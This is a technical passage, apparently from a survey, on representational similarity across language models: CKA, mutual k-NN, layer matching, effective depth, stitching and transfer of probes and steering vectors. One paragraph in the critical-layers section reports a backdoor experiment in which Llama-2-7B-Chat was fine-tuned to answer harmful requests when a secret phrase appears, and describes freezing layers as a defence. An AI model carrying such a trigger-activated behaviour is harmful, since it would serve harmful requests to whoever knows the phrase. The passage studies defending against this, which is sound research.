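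Kutlu tested the formula on 16 language models, using photographs and video clips with several captions each. For the clips, the formula's prediction from two captions was within 0.004 of the result of averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions. Before correction, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model. After correction, it scored lower than the Pythia models on the video clips. Within the Pythia family, uncorrected similarity fell as the models got larger, mostly because the wording of a caption affected larger models more. After correction, the direction of the trend depended on the dataset.

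### Shared relations without shared distances

CKA compares the whole set of texts and takes distances into account, while mutual k-NN compares only each text's nearest neighbors and ignores how far away they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. It connects all the texts in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the shortest total length, and counts the links that both trees contain. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also grew with model size after calibration, which suggests that convergence is not purely local.

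That evidence is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as mutual k-NN with k = 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that such a tree always includes the link from each text to its nearest neighbour, and finds that these links make up about 88% of the ones the models share. The models agree on the remaining links more often than chance would predict, but no trend with model size has been established.

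The result about distances is more convincing. The study reduced the weight of each shared link according to how much its length differed between the two models. When links that differed by about 10% got a weight of 0.37, 35% to 39% of the original overlap remained, for both neighbour lists and trees. When links that differed by 1% got that weight, less than 6% remained, and the growth with model size became weaker.

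Different training objectives can produce this pattern even if the models have learned the same thing. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves this for a small idealised case, in which two models with different loss functions learn from pairs of related items. If one model places three items at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from a reference item, the other may place them at 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The order is the same, so the neighbours are the same, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the models receive. Several of the theory's predictions failed for trained networks outside the idealised case, so this explanation is possible but not established.

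In another explanation, Bangachev and colleagues suppose that a hidden state is a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "red". On this account, different models represent an input with the same attributes but can differ in how strongly they weight them and which directions they use for them. Two inputs that share many attributes are then neighbours in every good model, while the exact distances vary.

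### Evidence from language models alone

The trends described so far are in the similarity between language models and vision models. None of the 204 pairs contained two language models, so these trends don't show that successive language models become more like each other.

Language models' representations are much more similar to each other than to those of vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports a mutual k-NN score of about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. On the same data, the score between Qwen3-8B and a vision model peaked at 0.143. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, six language models from different families ordered captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

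Some of this agreement comes from the test itself, because two language models read exactly the same words, while a vision model and a language model receive different information about a scene. Kutlu warns that shared observations inflate the similarity of two models of the same kind, and so compares such models on different captions of each scene. Using the same words is appropriate for testing whether Llama 2 and Llama 3 process a given prompt alike, but it overstates the evidence that both have learned the same structure in the world.

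In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided shared wording by inventing pairs of languages that use different symbols. Both languages in a pair build sentences from a hierarchy of rules, with the same upper rules but different lower ones. The researchers trained small transformers on these languages, in some cases a separate one for each language. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbours in the middle layers, even across separately trained networks, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more rules. This is good evidence that shared structure in the data is enough to produce similar neighbourhoods, at least in artificial languages.

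Real language models may share something shallower. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts related by topic clustered together reliably in three of four models, while synonyms with little resemblance in wording did so only in Mistral. The paper describes this as closer to shared statistics about which words occur together than to a common abstract meaning. Training data also matters in the results of Bangachev and colleagues, who found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of its frequency. Two models could therefore look more or less alike depending on how common the words in the test prompts are.

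### What convergence would leave open

Models can still differ greatly even when their similarity rises consistently with capability. At a similarity of 0.5, half of the neighbours in each list differ. If similarity rose steadily from 0.10 to 0.14 across a series of increasingly capable models, its correlation with capability would be close to 1, but most of the neighbours would still differ between models.

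Greater similarity also does not have to mean better models. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate samples of noisy data. For a two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. With as much noise as signal, the correlation is 0.17 when there are half as many training examples as input coordinates, falls to 0.08 at nine tenths as many, and rises to 0.50 at twice as many. More data can thus make two networks less alike before it makes them more alike. In both linear and nonlinear networks, stronger similarity did not always accompany lower error on new data.

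*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also points out that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. If dogs and leads nearly always appear together in the data, two models could give every text the same neighbours even though one tracks dogs and the other tracks leads. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis would have to take into account how models use their representations in actual tasks.

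If capable models converge, Llama 3 should be closer to other strong models than Llama 1 was, and that could take it further from Llama 1. A difference between the two generations would therefore be consistent with convergence. Neighbour lists also don't show how long hidden states are or how far they turn from layer to layer, so two generations could have identical neighbour lists and still have different norm profiles and adjacent-layer cosines.

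## Which layers of two models correspond

Layer 20 is nearly two thirds of the way through a 32-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. Comparing the two models therefore requires a rule for pairing their layers. Take layer 10 of the smaller model:

- Matching by number pairs it with layer 10 of the larger model.
- Matching by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total, pairs it with layer 25, because 10/32 = 25/80.
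- Matching by best similarity scores it against all 80 layers and takes the highest.

The first rule is right if a given piece of work takes the same number of layers in every model. The second is right if a deeper model spreads the same work evenly over more layers. The third assumes neither, but it always finds a match, even between unrelated models, and the match's score is biased upwards because it is the highest of many. The Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all have 32 layers, so the first two rules pair their layers identically, but layer 10 may still have a different role in each generation.

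### Reading an affinity matrix

An affinity matrix holds the similarity scores for every layer of one model against every layer of another, so it lets researchers check a matching rule instead of assuming it. Here is an invented example for a 3-layer model A and a 6-layer model B, with mutual k-NN as the score:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
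| A2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Matching layers by number uses the cells A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, which average 0.33. Matching them by relative depth uses A1–B2, A2–B4 and A3–B6, which average 0.47. The best match in each row scores 0.5. These best matches run diagonally from top left to bottom right, which means that the two models go through similar arrangements of the texts in the same order.

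If all 18 cells were 0.5, the models would agree just as well, but no layer of A would correspond to any particular layer of B. A square block of high scores means that each layer in a run of one model's layers is about equally similar to every layer in a run of the other's, so which pair scores highest within the block is mostly noise. A bend in the diagonal means that one model takes several layers to make a change that the other makes in one.

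### The comparison of 24 models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the layers of every pair among 24 open models. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers, and came from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, the developer of Falcon. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through each model and kept the last token's hidden state after every layer. For each pair of models, they scored each layer of one model against each layer of the other with mutual k-NN, using cosine distance and k = 10, and collected the scores in an affinity matrix.

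One of the texts is about training for ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share 7 of its 10 nearest neighbours. These include a baking quiz and a report of criminal charges in Sweden, which seem unrelated to climbing, but many of them end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share 6 of the text's 10 nearest neighbours, and Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 are all different from its ten at layer 10. Wolfram and Schein found no surface feature that connects the neighbours at the later layers.

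The later pair of layers is at almost the same relative depth in both models (94% and 95%), but in the earlier pair, layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama and layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma. Matching by relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. The example therefore shows close agreement between layers at broadly similar depths, but not that relative depth finds the best match.

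#### Two claims that need each other

Wolfram and Schein claim that a text tends to have different neighbours in layers at different depths of one model, and similar neighbours in layers at corresponding depths of different models.

Neither claim would mean much alone. Neighbours that change from layer to layer could be close to arbitrary, but arbitrary neighbours would not match across models from different companies. Two models could agree because every layer of both sorts texts by something obvious, such as the last word, but then the neighbours would not change with depth. If both claims hold, the models go through a series of different arrangements, and they share most of that series.

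#### The significance test

All 276 pairs of models had higher average similarity near the diagonal than away from it. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of at most 0.0000008 for each pair, but it wrongly assumes that the cells of a matrix are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, and all the cells in a row use the same layer. Wolfram and Schein therefore also cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells and built 100,000 scrambled matrices from randomly drawn blocks, which keeps the similarity between neighbouring cells but removes the overall pattern. Because the claim is about every pair, its significance depends on the pair with the largest p-value. That value was 0.0048, or 0.015 with blocks of 10 × 10, so the claim is still significant.

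The test is less demanding for models of very different depths. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, the "diagonal" pairs layer j of the shallower model with every layer from j to j + n − m of the deeper one. For two 32-layer models, the diagonal covers 32 of 1,024 cells, or 3%. For models with 32 and 80 layers, it covers 1,568 of 2,560 cells, or 61%. When depths differ this much, a significant result means that early layers of one model are unlike late layers of the other, but it is weak evidence of which layers correspond exactly.

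In the matrices, the best matches stay fairly close to equal relative depth, but Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, depart from it systematically. Their early layers match almost one to one, many middle layers of the larger model match a few of the smaller one's, and the late layers are all rather similar to one another. Wolfram and Schein find this pattern typical, with roughly the first 15 to 20 layers matching by layer number. They suggest, but haven't tested, that every model needs about the same number of layers to parse its input, while the more abstract work in the middle can take up as many layers as are available. Matching by layer number may therefore work better than matching by relative depth for the early layers of models with very different depths.

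#### Controls

The diagonal doesn't depend on k, since it appears even when each text has only one neighbour. Chance can't explain the scores either, because two unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of neighbours and practically never more than 2%. Middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones.

The choice of text matters much more. Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison with 2,048 random strings of 100 characters. Layers of different models still often gave strings the same neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all grouped together strings that ended in the same few characters, while middle layers of different models grouped strings differently. Two models can therefore have high similarity scores even if no particular layers correspond.

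A weak diagonal remained when one model was given English book passages and the other their German translations, so at least part of the correspondence doesn't depend on shared wording. The last control compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The diagonal was strong at all depths on web text, but the late layers were much less similar on prompts that give instructions. Comparing the models only on web text would have missed this effect of the tuning.

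*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about depth. It fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several depths, using about 1.55 million matched pairs of tokens, and used the receiving model's output matrix to generate text from the mapped vectors. The maps worked only at the top layers. But the output matrix normally receives final hidden states, so a map between two middle layers could fail this test even if every text had the same neighbours in both layers.

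### One number for a whole model

An affinity matrix can also compare a model's layers with each other. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, reduce such a matrix to one number. Their effective depth is unrelated to the earlier measure of the same name, which is the layer where updates start to strengthen the stream. They calculate it for a model with L layers as follows:

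1. Compute the CKA between every two layers.
2. For each distance k, average the scores of all pairs of layers that are k apart. Call this average ρ(k).
3. Divide L by one plus twice the weighted sum of these averages:

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1

The weight 1 − k/L is proportional to the number of pairs at distance k, so the formula simplifies to 1 divided by the average of all L × L cells in the matrix, including each layer's score of 1 with itself. The result is 1 if all layers have the same representation and L if every pair of different layers has a score of 0.

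#### The reference value

Even a model in which every layer contributes something new has an effective depth below 2. In the earlier example, each layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all the others, so the CKA between an earlier layer i and a later layer j is i/j. In a 3-layer model, the scores are 1/2 for layers 1 and 2, 1/3 for layers 1 and 3, and 2/3 for layers 2 and 3. Each of these scores appears twice in the matrix, and each layer scores 1 with itself, so the nine cells sum to 6. Their average is 2/3, which gives an effective depth of 1.5.

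In general, layer j adds 1 for itself and 2(1 + 2 + … + (j − 1))/j, or j − 1, for its pairs with earlier layers. The whole matrix therefore sums to 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2, and dividing L² by this sum gives:

reference value = 2L / (L + 1)

This is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.98 for 80. Gahtan and colleagues report the percentage by which each model falls below its reference, and call this the gap. A positive gap means the layers are more alike than in the example.

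#### Sixteen models

The team ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through sixteen models and averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each passage. They repeated the analysis with each token's vector first scaled to length 1, so that very long vectors would not dominate the average.

| Models | Layers | Gap | Gap with token vectors of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 410M | 6 to 24 | 24–28% | 30–38% |
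| Pythia, 1B and 1.4B | 16 and 24 | 23–26% | 40–42% |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B | 16 to 40 | 40–41% | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B | 24 to 64 | 32–44% | 43–45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | −18% | 34% |

In the main measurement, the gaps cluster by family. They are 23–28% for Pythia, 40–41% for OLMo-2 and 32–44% for Qwen3.5, even though the largest model in each family has at least 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Gahtan and colleagues infer from this that a family's design and training shape its layer pattern more than its size does. Gemma-3-12b is the only model above its reference, with an effective depth of 2.30.

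Gemma's position reverses when the analysis controls for long vectors. Scaling all token vectors to equal length makes its gap 34%, and removing the largest one or three principal components from each layer makes it 27–31%. The gap is also clearly positive when the analysis uses only the second token of each passage.

Averaging over tokens may explain why the first token has such an effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector is up to 310 times as long as the others, and it affects the average more in short passages than in long ones. Subtracting the mean over passages doesn't remove this difference, so in layers with massive activations, CKA may partly reflect passage length. Those layers would then look unlike neighboring layers, which would raise the effective depth.

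The same effect seems to account for much of the clustering. The first token's vector is at most 6 times as long as the others in OLMo-2 and Qwen3.5, which have large gaps, and 10 to 310 times as long in Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which have smaller gaps. When all vectors are scaled to the same length, every model of at least 1 billion parameters except Gemma has a gap of about 40–45%. The difference between families may therefore be mostly in a few very long vectors and not in how the layers process ordinary tokens.

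### Why a low effective depth does not mean unused layers

Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of 1.47, which is less than 5% of its 32 layers. This doesn't mean the other 95% are wasted, because the reference is only 6% of 32, and no layer in the reference example repeats any other. Dividing by the number of layers also makes deeper models look worse automatically, because the reference stays below 2 however many layers there are.

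The gap below the reference comes largely from updates that resemble one another. When Gahtan and colleagues recalculated the reference with each model's actual update sizes, every model still fell below it. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, every model was above it. Several layers can make similar changes that are all needed to reach the total, so the gap isn't evidence of waste either.

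Untrained versions of the same architectures, with random weights, also had effective depths of only 2–7% of their layers, although those layers do no useful work. Gahtan and colleagues emphasise how little trained models differ from untrained ones, but the difference is much larger when expressed as a gap. Training clearly affects the pattern, but not in a consistent direction. By their figures, it lowered the gap from about 43% to 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, raised it from about 23% to 44% in Qwen3.5-4B, and left it near 40% in OLMo-2-7B.

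Because CKA ignores rotation, it would also miss a layer that rotated the hidden states and so gave the next layer a completely different input. Effective depth also doesn't always reach its maximum when layers are very different. In a test with 32 layers of unrelated noise, it was 8.3 instead of 32 because of the chance similarity from the previous section, which is 1,024 / (10,000 + 1,024), or 0.093, for 10,000 inputs and 1,024 coordinates.

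A higher effective depth is not necessarily better. In a small 12-layer model, multiplying the residual stream by a constant below 1 at every step made older content fade. A factor of 0.75 left the effective depth unchanged. Factors of 0.5 and 0.25 raised it, but the models with those factors failed to learn. Among the five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower ratio of effective depth to number of layers tended to have higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.90), probably because the larger models are also deeper.

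### Finding the layers where representations change most

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* averages each layer's CKA with the layers nearest to it to find where in a model the representations change, which a single number for the whole model can't show. A dip in this average marks a layer where the arrangement of texts changes quickly. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average was low between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets and changed little after layer 15. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95.

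The dips help predict which layers matter most in later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning a model, the researchers restored a few neighbouring layers to their original version and measured how much the loss rose. It rose most around the layers that had the lowest CKA before fine-tuning. Across five chat and instruction-tuned models and five datasets, the rank correlation between CKA and the loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97.

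They also used the dips to protect a model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that taught it to answer harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appeared. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time. During fine-tuning, freezing the five layers with the highest CKA reduced the success rate to 17.7%, while freezing the five with the lowest reduced it to 9.0%.

In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.31 and 0.15. The base and chat versions have the same architecture and number of layers, so the relationship must depend on training. However, Gahtan and colleagues found almost no difference in effective depth between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Both results can be true, because training can shift the places where representations change, or alter their importance for fine-tuning, without changing an average over the whole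 matrix.

The dips also fall in different places in different models. They could be used to match layers by pairing the fastest-changing stretch of one model with that of another, even if the two stretches are at different relative depths.

### Architecture, training recipe and size

*StructLens* provides some direct evidence that layer patterns are more similar within a family than between families. At each layer, it links every token in a prompt to the earlier token with the most similar hidden state, and then compares layers by the number of links they share. The resulting matrices show "islands" of neighbouring layers with similar links. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had similar islands, as did Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, but the islands differed slightly between the two families. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison was visual and covered only two families with two sizes each.

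The island boundaries also show how relative depth can mislead. For one exam question, the last island began at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (a relative depth of 56%) and at layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B (75%). In both models, this was at or near the layer where the logit lens began predicting one of the answer letters A to D, which was layer 18 in Llama and about layer 22 in Qwen. Relative depth would pair Llama's layer 18 with Qwen's layer 16, which comes before this change in Qwen's predictions.

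Csordás and colleagues also found that, on school maths problems, the size of the later layers' updates relative to the residual stream stayed more stable in Qwen 3 than in the Llama models.

However, models in the same family don't always share the same pattern. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used CKA to compare Pythia models with 1, 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers were similar across sizes. In the 6.9-billion model, the layers formed three blocks: the first three, the last one and everything between. The middle layers of the 1- and 1.4-billion models were also similar to those of the 6.9-billion model. But the middle layers of the 2.8-billion model were unlike those of the other three, and its first block had only two layers.

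Performance improved steadily with size across the family, so the models' test results had not suggested an outlier. Brown and colleagues suggest that the 2.8-billion-parameter model may differ because each of its attention heads works with 80 coordinates, compared with 128 or 256 in the other three. The smallest Pythia models have only 64, so comparing them with the larger ones could have tested this explanation. Massive activations are another possible cause, because they can dominate CKA and typically start and end near the block boundaries. If they start one layer earlier in the 2.8-billion-parameter model or fall on different tokens, its middle layers could look unusual even if it processed ordinary tokens as the others do.

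Size alone seems to have the most predictable effect. A larger model usually has more layers, which stretches the sequence of arrangements, mostly in the middle. Other features change less with size. For example, the three OLMo-2 models have 16, 32 and 40 layers, but their gaps are within one percentage point of each other.

The effects of architecture and training are harder to separate, because a pattern that looks characteristic of a family can depend on how long its models have trained. In Gemma-3-4B, the gap was only 2% after full training but 44% with random starting weights, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the family's unusual values. A much smaller Gemma model also had a gap of about 41% after a short training run. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap fell from 44% after 2 billion tokens of training to 26% after 300 billion, while in OLMo-2-7B it stayed at 40–41% from 412 billion to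 3.5 trillion. *StructLens* found that large islands in the upper layers of OLMo-2-7B shrank during training.

None of these studies varied architecture, data and training length one at a time in large models, so comparisons between families or generations mix the effects of all three. Wolfram and Schein's 24 models include Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but neither Llama 1 nor Llama 2. Their results make it likely that the older models' layers would line up with Llama 3's on web text. If the depth patterns nevertheless differed, the cause could be the new tokeniser, the much longer training or a change in the first token's massive activation, and it would be impossible to tell which from the patterns alone.

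## Whether similar representations do the same work

A high similarity score between layers in two models means that the layers arrange a set of texts in much the same way. Showing that the models also hold the same information, or that they reach their answers by the same steps, requires separate evidence for each claim. Layers with similar geometry can differ in what information can be read from them, and even when that information is the same, later layers may use it differently.

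Suppose three models represent four sentences, each about sport or politics and each affirmed or negated:

| Sentence | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, affirmed | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |
| Sport, negated | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (10, −1) |
| Politics, affirmed | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 1) |
| Politics, negated | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | (−10, −1) |

The CKA between models A and B is above 0.999, but no readout can recover negation from B, because B gives a sentence and its negation the same vector. Models A and C have identical vectors, so any readout works equally well on both. If A's later layers multiply the second coordinate, which encodes negation, by 100 and C's multiply it by 0, only A's answers depend on negation.

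### Stitching

Stitching goes beyond geometry by testing whether one model can work with another's hidden states. It takes five steps:

1. Run a text through the early layers of model A and stop after a chosen layer.
2. Pass each token's hidden state h through a small map, usually Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector.
3. Put the results into model B's residual stream at a chosen layer and run B's remaining layers.
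4. Train only W and b, leaving both models as they are.
5. Compare the hybrid's prediction loss with B's own. The increase is the stitching penalty.

A small penalty means that A's early layers hold the information B's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert. The result applies in only one direction. In the example above, a map from A to B drops the second coordinate, but no map from B to A can restore it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formalises this by showing that training the map on prediction loss minimises the usable information about the task that B's states hold and A's lack.

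#### Results from 2023

Brown and colleagues stitched together small language models with three and four layers and different nonlinear functions in their feed-forward parts. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which its designers intended to make single neurons easier to interpret. Feeding SoLU states into a GeLU model hurt performance more than the reverse at every layer tested. The researchers suggest that GeLU states may contain more useful information. However, SoLU models also lost less performance than GeLU models when stitched to themselves, where a perfect map would copy its input. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from SoLU models being easier to stitch into.

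Brown and colleagues' other experiment needed no trained map, because its models were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Their coordinates therefore match, and one model's states can go straight into another. These are the BERT models from the earlier section on similarity measures, which perform alike on ordinary sentence pairs but very differently on unusual ones. The experiment compared the ten models that did best on the unusual pairs with the ten that did worst. On ordinary pairs, combining the early layers of a model from one group with the later layers of a model from the other barely lowered accuracy until the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. Swaps within a group barely lowered it even then. The two groups evidently build interchangeable early states but use them differently. One group relies on grammar and the other mostly on which words the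 two sentences share.

#### Larger models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined models of different sizes within three families. The table gives the prediction loss on web text (lower is better).

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
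| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. That is fair for GPT-2 small into medium, where the hybrid does about as well as the smaller model alone, but generous for Gemma, where the hybrid predicts much worse than either original model. The Gemma hybrid's loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 27, compared with 11 for the 9B model and 12 for the 2B model.

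Mapping a state from the smaller model to the larger one and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three families. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the two maps were trained to undo each other and the larger model's states have enough dimensions to hold everything in the smaller model's states.

#### The map can do the work

A map trained on the task can connect two representations that contain different information. Suppose model A has already classified a picture, and its state contains only the answer, (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog. Model B's state at the chosen layer describes fur, ears and background. The map can send (1, 0) to any vector that B's later layers classify as a cat, so the hybrid will classify perfectly even though A has discarded nearly everything in B's state. This is harder in next-token prediction, which has far more possible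 answers, but a map between states with 4,096 coordinates each has almost 17 million trainable weights.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that stitching with maps trained on task loss can rank other layers as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself, which should never happen. Such maps often produce hidden states unlike any that the receiving model normally has. The paper recommends training the map to reproduce the receiving model's own hidden states, which is close to what Chen and colleagues did.

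*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also argues that task loss is too forgiving, but that direct matching is too strict because it penalises differences that don't affect later layers. As a compromise, it trains the map so that the later layers behave as they normally do, up to the second-to-last layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a network with random weights as a control, since the hybrid's performance then can't come from anything the first network learned.

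Training the joined models themselves weakens the test further. *KLAS* (2026) joins Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, then fine-tunes the hybrid for ten epochs. Joining them at layers whose readouts predict similar next tokens gives better results. This is useful for building models of intermediate size, but after so much training, good performance is weak evidence of how well the original layers matched.

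### Transferring one concept at a time

A stitch tests the whole hidden state at once. To test a single concept, researchers can transfer a probe or a steering vector from one model to another. A linear probe is a direction whose dot product with a hidden state scores a concept, such as positive sentiment, so transferring one tests whether the two models hold the same information in matching directions. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden state to change what the model writes, so transferring one tests whether adding it has the same effect in both models.

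#### Within and between families

Probes and steering vectors can both transfer between models in the same family. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them to Pythia 160M by first mapping the larger model's states into the smaller one's coordinates. Averaged over eight classification tasks, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that made Gemma 2 answer in another language transferred well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

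Transfer is harder between model families. In small-scale tests on six Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, debiased CKA between families peaked at only 0.18 to 0.22, though those scores were all above chance. It reached 0.91 between the two Llama models, but that peak was at the earliest layers compared and is probably due largely to their shared tokeniser.

The same tests used linear maps, fitted on 10,000 general texts, to check whether the shared structure carries meaning from one model to another. A probe for sports news was 97% accurate after being moved from Llama 1B to Llama 3B, compared with 98.6% for a probe trained on Llama 3B itself. Probes transferred between Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B were 71% accurate for topic, 64% for toxicity, and near the 50% chance level for sentiment. A transferred readout for the next word was right 59% of the time within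 Llama and 5% of the time from Gemma to Qwen. The ceiling for the Gemma–Qwen test was only about 10%, so mismatched tokens may explain much of that failure.

#### Reading a concept and changing it

Even within one model, a direction that works well for detecting a concept can work badly for changing it. Suppose the average representations of positive and negative reviews differ by 2 in each of two coordinates. Among reviews of the same kind, the coordinates vary independently, with variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The best probe divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, giving the direction (2, 0.22), because the second coordinate separates the reviews less reliably. If the later layers rely mostly on the second coordinate, adding the probe's direction will barely change the output.

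In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this gap in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference between the averages. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well.

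They then transferred both kinds of direction between all three models, using maps fitted on neutral text. They scored probes by how often they ranked a random example with the concept above one without it, which is 50% by chance. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the native probe's advantage over chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native vector's effect, and kept a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The directions that detect a concept therefore seem to be more similar across these models than the directions that steer it.

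The evidence for that difference is suggestive. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The native probes were also nearly perfect, which pushes the probe figures towards 100%. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65–79% and led in nine comparisons. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps.

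Their probes still transferred much better than those in the small-scale tests. Their models were several times larger, and they measured only ranking. Accuracy also requires each score to fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold, and a slight offset in the map can push scores across it.

#### A generic push or a specific message

A transferred vector can improve a model's answers without carrying information specific to the question, for example by making the model more likely to answer "yes". *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the vector with one of equal length from a different story with the same correct answer. If both vectors help equally, the improvement doesn't come from information specific to the question.

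In one task, a model judged whether an action in a short story followed a given norm. Among a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, accuracy was 93.5% with the vector from the current story, 84.9% with one from a similar story, and 85.9% with none, so the current story's vector carried information specific to that story. Among three models derived from Qwen, the current story's vector was no better than one from a similar story, although a generic push towards the right answer had a strong effect. In a second task, choosing story endings, the Qwen-derived group showed a small gain in confidence but none in accuracy, and the result for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen group was uncertain.

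Xie and colleagues used the correct answer to orient every vector, so the accuracy gain doesn't show that information about the answer passed from one model to another. Their map also transmitted only two dimensions, and they fixed the vector's length, so the only story-specific information was a single angle.

### How context moves concepts

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found much closer agreement between families. They compared 23 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and Pythia families. At matching relative depths, debiased CKA was above 0.7 for most of the pairs they show, compared with about 0.2 in the small-scale tests. The difference probably comes largely from the inputs. The small-scale tests used varied web text, whereas Hu and colleagues read the vector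 of a chosen word in a controlled setting, often the same sentence with only that word changed.

They also studied how context moves a word's vector. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others that draw attention to things like feelings or typical situations. They then subtracted the word's vector in the neutral sentence from its vector in each of the others to get its displacement.

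One test of whether models share the pattern of displacements used one model to predict displacements in another. To predict the displacement of a held-out word such as "plum" in Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure finds the words whose displacements are most similar to that of "plum" in Qwen2.5-7B. It then averages those words' displacements in Llama, weighted by the similarities from Qwen. The procedure needs no map between the models' coordinates, because Qwen supplies only the weights. The predictions for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models were clearly better than predictions with shuffled weights.

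Similarity between models fell substantially when the researchers scrambled the contexts but kept the same words, so shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain the agreement. Models with higher scores on the MMLU exam were also more similar to Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78), though better models may simply have better training data. The correlation with model size was weaker and not significant (0.31).

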